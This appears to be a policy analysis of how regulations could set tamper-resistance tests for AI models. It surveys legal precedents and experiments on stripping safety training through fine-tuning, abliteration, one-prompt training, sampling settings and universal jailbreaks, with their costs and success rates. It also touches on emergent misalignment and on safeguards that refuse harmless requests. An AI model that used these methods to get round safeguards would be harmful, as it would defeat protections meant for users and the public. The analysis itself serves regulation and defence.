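A rule for AI models could also set a separate budget for each method of attack, since an hour of fine-tuning and an hour of writing jailbreaks are not equally dangerous.

A safe is meant to delay a burglar until someone arrives. One safe dealer's guidelines, based on conversations with insurers, suggest keeping up to $100,000 in a TL-15 safe, or $200,000 if the owner also has a burglar alarm. But nobody will interrupt a person who is fine-tuning a downloaded model at home.

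### Engines and radio scanners

An engine manufacturer could cheat on emissions by certifying its engine at a clean setting that owners can easily change. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule on adjustable parameters, 40 CFR 1068.50, therefore requires engines to meet the emission standards throughout the "practically adjustable" range of each setting. For an engine of up to 30 kilowatts, a physical setting is practically adjustable if a typical user can change it with ordinary tools in 15 minutes, using parts that cost no more than $30. For an engine between 30 and 560 kilowatts, it is practically adjustable if a qualified mechanic can change it in 60 minutes, using parts that cost no more than $60. These limits exclude labour and tools and are in 2020 dollars, which manufacturers adjust for inflation.

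This is the closest match to the condition for AI models given earlier. It fixes a budget and holds the manufacturer responsible for every modification within it. It also assumes a more skilled attacker for a larger engine, as a tamper rule might for a more dangerous model. The same rule treats electronic settings as adjustable if people can change them with any available tool, including devices that alter computer code, unless the manufacturer protects them with a password or encryption. Open-weight developers can't protect their models this way, because anyone who runs a model on their own computer needs the weights in usable form.

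Under 47 CFR 15.121, a Federal Communications Commission rule, radio scanners, which search across many frequencies, must not pick up the cellular telephone bands, and users must not be able to "readily" alter them to do so. The rule names methods that count as ready alteration instead of setting a time limit. They include clipping or adding a simple component such as a diode, replacing a plug-in chip, and reprogramming a chip with access codes or a personal computer. A list for AI might name LoRA fine-tuning, model merging, and changing a model's internal activity to suppress refusals. A manufacturer would know that its product had to resist the listed methods, but would be much less sure about a new one.

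The scanner rule also requires a design in which attempts at modification will probably leave the receiver inoperable. This is a legal precedent for the self-destructing defences that some AI researchers are trying to build. The approach suits scanners because an eavesdropper can't use a broken one, whereas an attacker can sometimes still use a damaged model. Manufacturers applying for approval must assess how vulnerable their scanner is to modification and describe the features that prevent it, so someone at least has to think about the problem before the product goes on sale.

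### Scoring an attack with Common Criteria

Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, falls between a fixed test and an open list of factors. It has legal weight in Europe. Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro (2026) describe it as the basis of the EU's first cybersecurity certification scheme. Evaluators follow its *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) to look for ways to break a product and score how demanding each one is. The general scoring table gives points for five factors.

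| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; two weeks 2; a month 4; two months 7; three months 10; rising to 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several kinds of expert 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Access to the product | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; custom-made 7; several custom-made items 9 |

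Suppose that the easiest successful attack on a network device takes an expert (6 points) three weeks (4, because it falls within a month). The expert needs restricted design documents (3), easy access to the device (1) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 18. Scores from 14 to 19 mean the attack requires an attacker of "Moderate" potential, so the device resists attackers only up to the level below, "Enhanced-Basic".

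An afternoon of fine-tuning on an open-weight model scores much lower. It takes less than a day (0) and a proficient person (3), with public knowledge (0), unlimited access (0) and standard equipment (0), for a total of 3. An evaluator who regarded rented AI chips as specialised equipment would score it 7. Both totals are below 10, the lowest score at which a product counts as resistant to even "Basic" attackers.

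Access will always score zero for a model that anyone can download. Knowledge usually will too, although a developer might keep some details of its defence secret. The rest of the score has to come from time, expertise and equipment. A defence that took an expert (6) between two weeks and a month (4) to defeat with standard equipment would score exactly 10.

The arithmetic is less objective than it looks. Evaluators can disagree about whether someone is "proficient" or "expert", a difference of three points, and adding the points together implies that extra months can make up for a lack of skill. The table also has no separate entry for computing costs. But it does let evaluators who disagree identify which line they scored differently.

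Guidance for particular products can change faster than the standard. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, issued *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* in February 2025, 18 months after its 2023 version. Another European standard, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (iTeh Standards, 2022), describes a method that plans the evaluators' work within a set time and also calculates attack potential. The time limit keeps the cost of testing predictable, which would matter to a small AI developer.

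### "Readily" in firearms law

American firearms statutes use "readily" to describe easy modification but do not define it. The definition of a machine gun, quoted in the Federal Register (2026), includes a weapon that "can be readily restored to shoot" automatically. The Gun Control Act, quoted in an appeals court opinion on FindLaw, covers a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire.

Courts worked out the meaning of "readily restorable" case by case. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), a federal appeals court held that a machine gun was readily restorable even though the work would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. In *United States v. Seven Miscellaneous Firearms* (1980), a trial court held that guns were not readily restorable when the work needed a master gunsmith and $65,000 of equipment. Many cases could fall between those two.

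The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) then defined "readily" in a rule that the Attorney General signed on April 11, 2022, according to ATF's *Summary of Final Rule 2021R-05F*. The definition, in 27 CFR 478.11, describes "readily" as "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy" and lists eight factors: time, ease, expertise, equipment, availability of parts, expense, scope (how much of the object has to change) and feasibility (whether the process would damage or destroy it). Most of these resemble the Common Criteria factors, and feasibility serves the same purpose as the usefulness limit in a test for AI models. But the rule doesn't assign points to the factors or set a threshold.

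The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). The majority discussed a kit that a novice had built into a working pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos. The Court considered that easy enough for the law to cover the kit, so it did not have to say how much more work would have put a kit outside the law. Factor tests handle clear cases like this well, and a model that loses its refusals after an afternoon of fine-tuning would probably also be a clear case.

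The Court decided only whether the statute authorised the rule. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Judge Reed O'Connor of a federal court in Texas held that the rule's key definitions were too vague to satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process, and that its restrictions also violated the Second Amendment. The Firearm Blog's *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional* quotes the judge's complaint that the test amounted to "guesswork and intuition". The eight factors were not exhaustive, and the rule did not explain how to weigh them or how much was enough.

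The ruling protects only the company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The Justice Department had already answered the vagueness objection when it issued the rule, arguing that courts had repeatedly upheld "readily" in the definition of a machine gun (reproduced in the Vermont Legislature's *DOJ and ATF Rules and Regulations*, 2024). The definition may change anyway. AmmoLand's *ATF to Keep Biden Era Frames and Receivers Rule in Place* (2026) reports that the government told a court in April that it planned a revised rule.

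A civil rule for AI developers would also be easier to defend than a firearms rule that can send people to prison. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court said that economic regulation faces a less strict vagueness test and that courts tolerate more vagueness when penalties are civil. But O'Connor's criticism would apply unchanged to a clause that only told a regulator to consider an attacker's "time, cost and skill". Adding a Common Criteria-style points table would address most of that criticism.

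### California's labels on AI-made media

California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, requires hidden labels in AI-generated images, video and audio to resist removal. It applies to providers whose generators have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a label in each file that identifies, as far as is feasible and reasonable, the provider, the system and the time of creation. The label must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". AB 853 later moved the start date to August 2, 2026. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a separate violation.

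The law doesn't say for whom removal must be "extraordinarily difficult", with what tools or for how long, though the phrase sounds far stricter than "reasonably robust". The feasibility qualifier also offsets much of that apparent strictness. If a free program could strip every known kind of label in a second, a provider could argue that nothing better was feasible and that it had complied, though the state could reply that a rival's labels lasted longer.

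SB 942's licensing provisions are more relevant to fine-tuning. A provider that licenses its system to another business must contractually require the licensee to preserve the system's ability to add labels. If the provider learns that a licensee has modified the system so that it can no longer add them, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Revocation works only if the provider can cut off access, so AB 853 also regulates distribution. From January 1, 2027, websites that offer AI systems for download must not knowingly make available a system that fails to add the required labels.

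### What carries over to AI models

The table sorts these rules by how they decide what is hard enough.

| Rule | Kind | Who attacks, and with what | When the product fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child-resistant packaging | Fixed test | 50 to 200 small children, hands and teeth, 10 minutes | Too many children get in, or too few adults can use it |
| UL 687 safes | Fixed test | Expert testers with blueprints, listed tools, 15 to 60 minutes | The testers get in once |
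| Drug safes | Fixed budgets | A set number of man-minutes or man-hours for each method | Someone gets in within the budget |
| Engine settings | Fixed budgets | A typical user or a mechanic, 15 or 60 minutes, $30 or $60 of parts | An adjustment within the budget breaks the emission limit |
| Radio scanners | Listed methods, with an open-ended standard | A user with simple parts or a computer | The user can readily add the cellular bands |
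| Common Criteria | Multi-factor, with points | Whoever the easiest successful attack requires | That attack scores too low |
| Firearms, "readily" | Multi-factor, without points | Eight factors, no threshold | An official or court finds the change easy enough |
| SB 942 labels | Neither | Unspecified | Removal is not "extraordinarily difficult", so far as feasible |

A drafter can borrow the form of the fixed tests almost unchanged. These tests also leave engineers free to choose the defence. The packaging rules, for example, forbid the Commission from prescribing particular designs. The drafter cannot borrow the figures as readily, because model weights differ from bottles and safes in ways that affect what a pass means.

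The packaging rules accept that up to a fifth of the children will get in, because each child opens only one bottle. But if one person strips a model's safety training and posts the result, everyone else can download it without needing the first person's skill or budget. If 1,000 people attack a model independently, each with a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. A model could therefore defeat 99 percent of attackers, which would be an excellent result for a bottle, and still almost certainly end up stripped. The test for safes is the better pattern for deliberate tampering, because expert testers attack with full knowledge of the design and a single success is enough to fail the product.

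Common Criteria guidance for smart cards offers a way to put this into the score, because it gives separate points for finding an attack and for repeating it on another card. Repeating an attack on a card still takes time and equipment, while repeating one on a model takes only a download. A score for models that included points for repetition would therefore credit the developer with effort that most attackers never make.

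Attacks on software also improve over time, whereas four-year-olds are physically no better equipped to open a bottle than they were in 1973. People who remove safeguards share code, and the same money buys more computing as prices fall. If the price of computing halved every two years, $1,000 would buy four times as much after four years. The engine rule raises its dollar limits with inflation, but a rule for AI might have to lower its limit to permit the same amount of computing, and that would not account for cheaper methods of attack developed in the meantime. Certificates under the EU's Common Criteria scheme last at most five years, and a manufacturer can often repair a product during that period. An open-weight developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, so the budget at release needs some allowance for later attacks.

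The child-resistant packaging test suits accidental tampering much better than deliberate tampering, because accidental damage is mostly confined to the fine-tuning business's own copy of the model. A regulator could take a sample of ordinary fine-tuning jobs and require the model's refusals to survive, say, 90 percent of them, much as the packaging rules require a package to resist most of the children in a test group.

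## Experiments on removing safety training from downloadable models

Researchers have removed the safety training of many open-weight models since 2023. One team removed it from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200, and within a year another researcher did the same to a newer model of the same size for under $3. Some of the latest methods use a single training prompt or no training at all. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a rule about ordinary use has to cover customers who mean no harm. Most of these experiments measure only whether a model complies with harmful requests, and a model that complies may still give useless answers.

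### Fine-tuning on harmful examples

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open-weight chatbot with 7 billion weights, on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. They then sent it 330 other requests, covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibited, and used GPT-4 to score each answer from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. The original model's answers scored 5 on 0.3 percent of the requests. That rose to 50 percent after training on 10 examples and 80 percent after training on 50 or 100.

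The ten-example attack took five training steps. A tester with the 500-step budget mentioned earlier could run it 100 times with different settings. Training on ten examples had an even larger effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune, and cost less than $0.20.

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) found that a larger model was no safer. The experiment used LoRA on a compressed copy of the 70-billion-weight version, with one chip. A budget of under $200 covered renting the chip and generating the harmful training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, and the fine-tuned model refused 5. Fine-tuning changed the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 62 to 63 percent. The fine-tuned model also stopped refusing most requests about copyrighted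 text, which the training examples had not covered.

In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) reduced the computing cost of removing safety training to less than $0.50 for Llama 3 8B and less than $2.50 for Llama 3 70B. Fine-tuning took five minutes for the smaller model and 45 minutes for the larger one. On a chip that Google provides for free, fine-tuning the smaller model took half an hour. Each run produces a file of less than 100 megabytes that other people can add to their own copy of the model. The costs exclude the training data, which consisted of thousands of harmful questions and answers from earlier projects.

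According to Volkov, the computing time needed to remove safety training fell from hundreds of chip-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. This comparison exaggerates the progress in attacks because it holds the model's exam score constant instead of its size, and by 2024 a model with 8 billion weights scored about as well as an earlier one with 65 billion. Computing time has therefore fallen less for the largest available model. The 2022 figure is also an extrapolation from a smaller training run.

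### One prompt, or no training

Microsoft researchers have since shown that an attacker needs almost no harmful data. Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, trained models on one prompt, a request for a fake news article that could cause panic, without a sample answer. Each model wrote several answers, another AI model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the weights to make the most compliant answers more likely. Microsoft (2026) reports that training on this prompt reliably removed the safety training of all 15 models tested, which have between 7 billion and 20 billion weights.

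One of them was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Before the training, it fulfilled 13 percent of the requests in Sorry-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harm. Afterwards it fulfilled 93 percent, including most requests in categories unrelated to fake news. So even a rule that protects only refusals about biological weapons must let the tester train on other subjects.

The experiment also suggests that the number of examples is a poor measure of an attacker's budget. This attack would fall within a limit of "ten harmful examples", even though the model generated and learned from many answers during training. A commercial model, GPT-4.1, graded those answers, a step that training on human-written examples would not need. Computing time or money would capture more of the effort.

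The training's effect inside the models is less clear. Russinovich and colleagues asked one of Google's Gemma models to rate the harmfulness of 100 requests on a scale from 0 to 9. Its average rating fell from 7.97 to 5.96 after the one-prompt training. The model may have become worse at recognising harm, or its stated ratings may have shifted along with its other answers without the model getting worse at recognising harm. The second explanation is plausible because the probes described earlier still separated harmful from harmless requests after harmful fine-tuning.

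Weight editing, often called abliteration, involves no fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found in 13 chat models that refusal depends largely on one pattern in the model's internal activity. The models mostly stopped refusing when the pattern was suppressed and began to refuse when it was added. Abliteration changes the weights so that the model can no longer produce the pattern. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that the method takes a few hundred prompts and a single chip.

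Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way. The attack success rate on three sets of requests rose from 5–13 percent to 85–97 percent. But they tried 96 versions of the edit and counted a request as fulfilled if any of the 96 resulting copies fulfilled it, so any single copy may have done worse. On a model hardened against fine-tuning, for example, one randomly chosen edit succeeded on 4 percent of the requests in one set, compared with 73 percent when success by any of the 96 counted.

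The pass condition given earlier applies to each modified copy separately, so the 97 percent figure would not count. A drafter might prefer to count the whole batch, since an attacker can keep a dozen copies and ask them all each question. Either choice is defensible, but the rule must specify whether copies are judged separately or together.

Newer models are not consistently harder to edit. The developer of ARA, a recent editing method that adjusts chosen weights without looking for a single pattern, reported that older pattern-based edits were becoming "woefully inadequate" on the latest models. Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer models with between 4 billion and 32 billion weights, using 972 harmful requests. After pattern-based edits, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point lower than the older model's to 37 points higher. After ARA, it ranged from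 26 points lower to 34 points higher. Only one increase, for pattern-based edits in the OLMo pair, clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs.

Each of Young's searches tried 100 edits and rejected those that changed the start of the model's answers too much, so an attacker who searched longer might remove refusals that survived here. The results also depended on which requests were tested. The newer Gemma model appeared more resistant to pattern-based edits because it kept refusing requests for malicious code, but the result reversed on the public test sets. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a new model as harder to strip of its safety training, even if a competitor had accurate results from other requests that showed the opposite.

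Edited models can also change in ways unrelated to refusal. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and edited models on a betting task and found that the edited models bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba. The edit also made Gemma express less confidence and Qwen express more. Worse instruction-following did not explain these changes, so an ordinary usefulness test could easily miss them.

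### What removal has cost

The table gives the attacks for which the experiments report the most complete figures. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Model and experiment | Examples or steps | Computing or money | Harmful requests fulfilled, before → after | Usefulness score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qi and colleagues | 10 examples, 5 steps | — | 0.3% → 50% | — |
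| Same model and experiment | 100 examples, 50 steps | — | 0.3% → 80% | — |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B, Lermen and colleagues | Synthetic harmful examples | One chip, under $200 with data | 5% → 99% (requests not refused) | MMLU 62 → 63 |
| Llama 3 8B, Volkov | Thousands of examples | 5 minutes, under $0.50 without data | 4% → 96% (chemical and biological requests) | MMLU 58.0 → 57.5; school mathematics 76.0 → 67.6 |
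| Llama 3 70B, Volkov | Thousands of examples | 45 minutes, under $2.50 without data | 7% → 96% (chemical and biological requests) | MMLU 72.3 → 74.3; school mathematics 91.6 → 87.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Russinovich and colleagues | 1 prompt, usually 1 to 10 passes | — | 13% → 93% | MMLU 49 → 55; following instructions 69 → 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Kuo and colleagues | 256 prompts, no training, 96 edits | — | 5–13% → 85–97% (any copy) | — |

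The success rates cannot be compared across rows because Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the highest harm score, while Lermen and colleagues counted every answer that was not a refusal. Within a row, though, the change is so large that the counting method could hardly explain it.

Whether an attack counts under the sample clause can depend on which exam measures usefulness. With the clause's 10 percent limit and MMLU as the test, the attacks on Llama 3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B would both count. But the Llama model lost about 11 percent of its score in school mathematics, and GPT-OSS-20B lost about 14 percent in following instructions, so a regulator that chose either of those tests would exclude a successful attack. Volkov used shortened exams, so a difference of a few points may be noise. A drafter could reduce the problem by averaging several exams, as Russinovich and colleagues did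 when they compared methods. On average, their modified models kept almost all of their usefulness.

Only three rows list a price, and the prices don't all cover the same things. The lowest ones leave out the cost of the data, the failed attempts and the researchers' time.

### When harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals

A company might fine-tune a chatbot on ordinary lessons to tutor high school students and never test its refusals, because the original model's refusals were good. Qi and colleagues use a similar case to explain why accidental damage to those refusals could go unnoticed until a student got a dangerous answer.

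They tested the risk by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on three popular datasets of harmless tasks, using Meta's recommended settings. The share of harmful requests whose responses received the top harm score rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent after training on Alpaca, from 0.6 to 12.1 percent with Dolly, and from zero to 18.8 percent with LLaVA-Instruct, which trains models to discuss images. All three results would exceed the 5 percent limit in the sample clause given earlier. Faster, rougher training settings generally did more damage.

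Refusals about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than other refusals in every case that Qi and colleagues compared. An average over all kinds of harm could therefore hide a large loss in one protected behaviour, or make a developer fail the test because of losses in behaviour that the rule does not protect.

More recent experiments have produced larger losses with less data. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several families of models on just 100 harmless examples. Attack success rates rose from nearly zero to 85.7 percent in the worst case, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10 percent. In the main analysis, the researchers had done the safety training themselves, and a large developer's safety training might hold up better.

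Customers would benefit from being able to identify dangerous examples before fine-tuning. Earlier research suggested that a few unusual examples cause most of the damage because they push the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety training. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on the examples with the most conflict, those with the least, or a random set. All three sets damaged refusals to a similar degree. Conflicting examples may be enough to cause the loss, but removing them would not have prevented it in this experiment. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that ordinary content filters don't help either, because harmless examples contain nothing for them to catch.

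Guo and colleagues trace the loss to the last layers of the model, which turn its internal activity into words. They estimated how strongly the model tended towards refusal and towards compliance at each layer. After the harmless fine-tuning, the tendency to refuse still grew from layer to layer, but the tendency to comply grew earlier and ended up stronger. This would explain why repair is easy. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and starting the model's answer with a refusal-style phrase halved the attack success rate without any training.

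Repair did not work as well for Qi and colleagues. When they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, the share of answers with the top harm score rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent. Mixing in 250 safety examples lowered that share to 21.8 percent, and 1,000 examples did no better. Guo and colleagues found that using LoRA instead of full fine-tuning reduced the early damage, but the protection weakened as the training data grew.

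A rule about accidents can use these remedies because the customer has good reason to cooperate. It could require the developer to supply safety examples and recommended settings with the model, and the regulator's sample of ordinary fine-tuning jobs, suggested earlier, could use both. It could also require a business to repeat the refusal test before deploying a fine-tuned model. These measures would not stop someone who wants to remove the refusals.

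Fine-tuning can also cause misbehaviour that a refusal test would not detect. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and the models then gave hostile or dangerous answers to some questions unrelated to code. Russinovich and colleagues describe this as broad misalignment arising from unsafe examples in a single domain. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) groups it with work in which models picked up behavioural traits from seemingly unrelated training data.

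The flawed code used as training data in Betley's experiment was not harmless, although a business could conceivably have a file of such code without knowing it. This kind of damage appears in answers to innocent requests, so a tester who sends only harmful ones would learn little about it. A clause about refusals does not cover it either, so legislators who want protection against it have to name it as a protected behaviour and require a test with ordinary questions.

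### Whether the answers would help anyone

A successful attack proves that safety training can be removed from that model at the reported cost, but a failed attack proves much less, because a different method or more attempts might have worked. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering, using many settings, and found at least one highly effective attack on each of 21 open-weight models.

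The largest model in the table has 70 billion weights, which is small by current standards, but size alone probably offers little protection. Young cites a study of 24 open models in which the type of safety training and the model's design predicted how well editing worked, while size did not. Larger models do cost more to edit. Lermen and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-weight model needs 35 gigabytes of memory or more when heavily compressed, so a model with a trillion weights would need at least 500 gigabytes, or about seven large chips instead of one. At the rate implied by Volkov's figures, seven chips would rent for less than $25 an hour. This is a rough estimate, and communication between the chips would add to it, but the total would still be far below the cost of training such a model.

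A more serious limitation is that refusal tests do not measure real help with serious harm, and some barely measure compliance. A common shortcut is to search answers for phrases such as "I cannot". Young cites a comparison with human judgements in which this method scored 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. WildGuard, the automatic judge that Young used, scored 0.61, and judges fine-tuned for the purpose scored about 0.81.

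Even a perfect test of whether a model complies with harmful requests would not show whether its answers work. Russinovich and colleagues report that, after weight editing, GPT-OSS-20B had an attack success rate of 98 percent on two common sets of harmful requests but scored 18 percent on StrongREJECT, which also grades the quality of answers. The tests use different requests, so quality may not explain the whole gap. Still, if a rule set the maximum score at 20 percent, the same edited model would pass on StrongREJECT and fail on the other two.

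In another experiment that Young cites, suppressing a single pattern raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 10 to 47 percent but raised its score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50.

These tests don't measure "uplift," the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point's term for how much a model adds to what a person could put together from ordinary public sources. A confident but wrong answer provides no uplift. By this standard, removing the safety training from an old model may have done little damage. Lermen and colleagues themselves considered the misuse risk from the models of their time limited and were more concerned about future ones.

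*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, comes closer to measuring uplift. It removes a model's safeguards and separately scores its dangerous knowledge, compliance and general writing quality. High scores on all three would be good reason for concern, but they would measure the model's abilities, not what a person can do with it. None of the experiments in the table compared people who had a model without safeguards with people who had only a search engine.

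## Experiments with prompts, settings and hosted fine-tuning

Users of hosted models can work only through prompts, the provider's settings and sometimes a fine-tuning service. Expert testers who use only prompts now need hours to defeat some of the best-defended hosted systems, while other systems can still be defeated for less than $100. Much of the improvement comes from filters and monitoring, which a downloaded copy doesn't have. A rule therefore has to treat hosted systems differently from published weights.

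### The effort of finding a jailbreak

Most of the measurements concern universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that work on a wide range of harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives the time that the institute's experts needed to find one, which they had done for every system they tested. Davies gives more times in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the same testing, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its safety report on that model, includes another of the institute's results.

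FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) instead estimates how much money an attacker would spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as cyberattacks. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreak techniques, sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading systems, and then estimated the spending of an attacker who had the toolkit.

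| Source | System and type of misuse | Effort to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A leading system, biological | 10 minutes, with a publicly known method |
| UK AI Security Institute | Another leading system, released six months later, biological | Over 7 hours, with a new method |
| Davies | One system, biological | About 5 hours |
| Davies | The same system, other harms | About 10 minutes |
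| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 before its final fixes, cyber | 6 hours |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | xAI's Grok 4.5, every field tested | $58, or $24 for cyber alone |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

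The rows from Davies matter most to someone drafting a rule. That system would count as resisting for five hours under a clause that protects only refusals about biological weapons, but for ten minutes under a clause about "harmful requests". Companies have put much more effort into preventing a few kinds of misuse than into preventing the rest.

All of these figures depend on the attacker. Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and the institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. FAR.AI's headline prices assume little effort or skill. For some models, an expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The figures also cover finding a jailbreak but not using it. The ten-minute time was so short because somebody had already published the method.

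Account bans complicate the comparison further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help can lose access. An ordinary attacker might therefore not get seven uninterrupted hours, though a determined one could open new accounts. If a regulator's testers are exempt from bans, the hours they record will understate how hard the attack is for everyone else.

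Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws, add some evidence. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a prototype of its filters for a week. Anthropic estimated that 339 people spent 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. A bounty programme for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, which is encouraging, but that is less than a third of the effort spent on the earlier contest.

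Greater capability alone has not made models much harder to jailbreak. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that scores on a hard science exam explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. Investment in defences seems to matter far more. FAR.AI reports that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against, and it has proposed those defences as a minimum standard. A legislator could use this standard much as the radio scanner rule uses its list of easy alterations. A provider whose model fell to an attack covered by the standard would have trouble arguing that nothing better was feasible.

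### Testing against a larger budget

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with a scoring method that a rule could copy. An automated attacker converses with the model and adapts to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. This is much stricter than an average score, since even a 1 percent chance of failure per attempt makes at least one failure likely when *n* is large.

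The largest companies now use far more computing to search for jailbreaks than anyone has considered for fine-tuning tests. OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in its GPT-5.6 models. One part of the equivalent search for Astra took about 200,000 chip-hours, counting only the computing used by the model under attack. Even at $1 an hour, that part would cost $200,000, which is 200 times the $1,000 budget in the sample clause. The Astra search found additional jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), and OpenAI added defences against them.

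Four private testing firms then found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's demanding criteria. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. A jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid, and its severity also depended on how well the model still performed relevant tasks. This second test resembles the usefulness limit in the sample clause. Because of it, the model may have given some forbidden answers even though the firms found no jailbreak that met the criteria.

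Stronger safeguards also block more legitimate work. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3 percent of harmless requests, down from 99 percent. A rule for hosted systems therefore needs a second pass mark for how well the product serves ordinary users, as the packaging tests suggest.

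### Settings on offer and settings out of reach

In 2023, Huang and colleagues showed in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* that changing sampling settings alone could defeat safety training. Developers had mostly tested refusals at the default settings. By varying the settings and leaving out the system prompt, they raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to more than 95 percent in some of the 11 open-weight models they tested. No single setting was that effective, because they tried dozens of settings per request and kept the most harmful answer.

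A provider that hosts a model can remove settings such as temperature, the main control on randomness. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, did not let customers change the temperature. Someone who runs a downloaded model can always change it, because their own software picks the words.

This suggests a rule like the one for adjustable engine settings. A hosted model would have to pass at every setting its provider offers. An open-weight model would have to pass at any sampling setting and with any system prompt or none, and the developer could not excuse a failure by citing the recommended defaults.

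The newer evidence mostly concerns settings that providers loosen on purpose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that the previous version, Fable 5, had filters that detected cybersecurity tasks and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks, while Mythos 5 scored far higher. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model, so the result of a capability test could depend on which product the tester used.

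OpenAI's Daybreak Blue is one such setting, a version of its safeguards for approved security professionals. In OpenAI's tests, it raised Astra's completion rate from 2.4 to 92 percent for exploits that prove a flaw is real, and from 7.4 to 76.9 percent for simulated attacks on a client's systems. Astra still fully completed only 3.5 percent of the requests in a separate test of arbitrary cyber tasks. A regulator that tested only the approved setting might conclude that Astra's safeguards had failed, although OpenAI had deliberately relaxed them for people it had checked.

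It makes sense to test each version against the people who can access it. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that developers report whether safeguards are adequate for each major configuration, instead of once per model. For Daybreak Blue, a regulator would mainly want to know how easily someone could get approval under a false name or take over an approved account.

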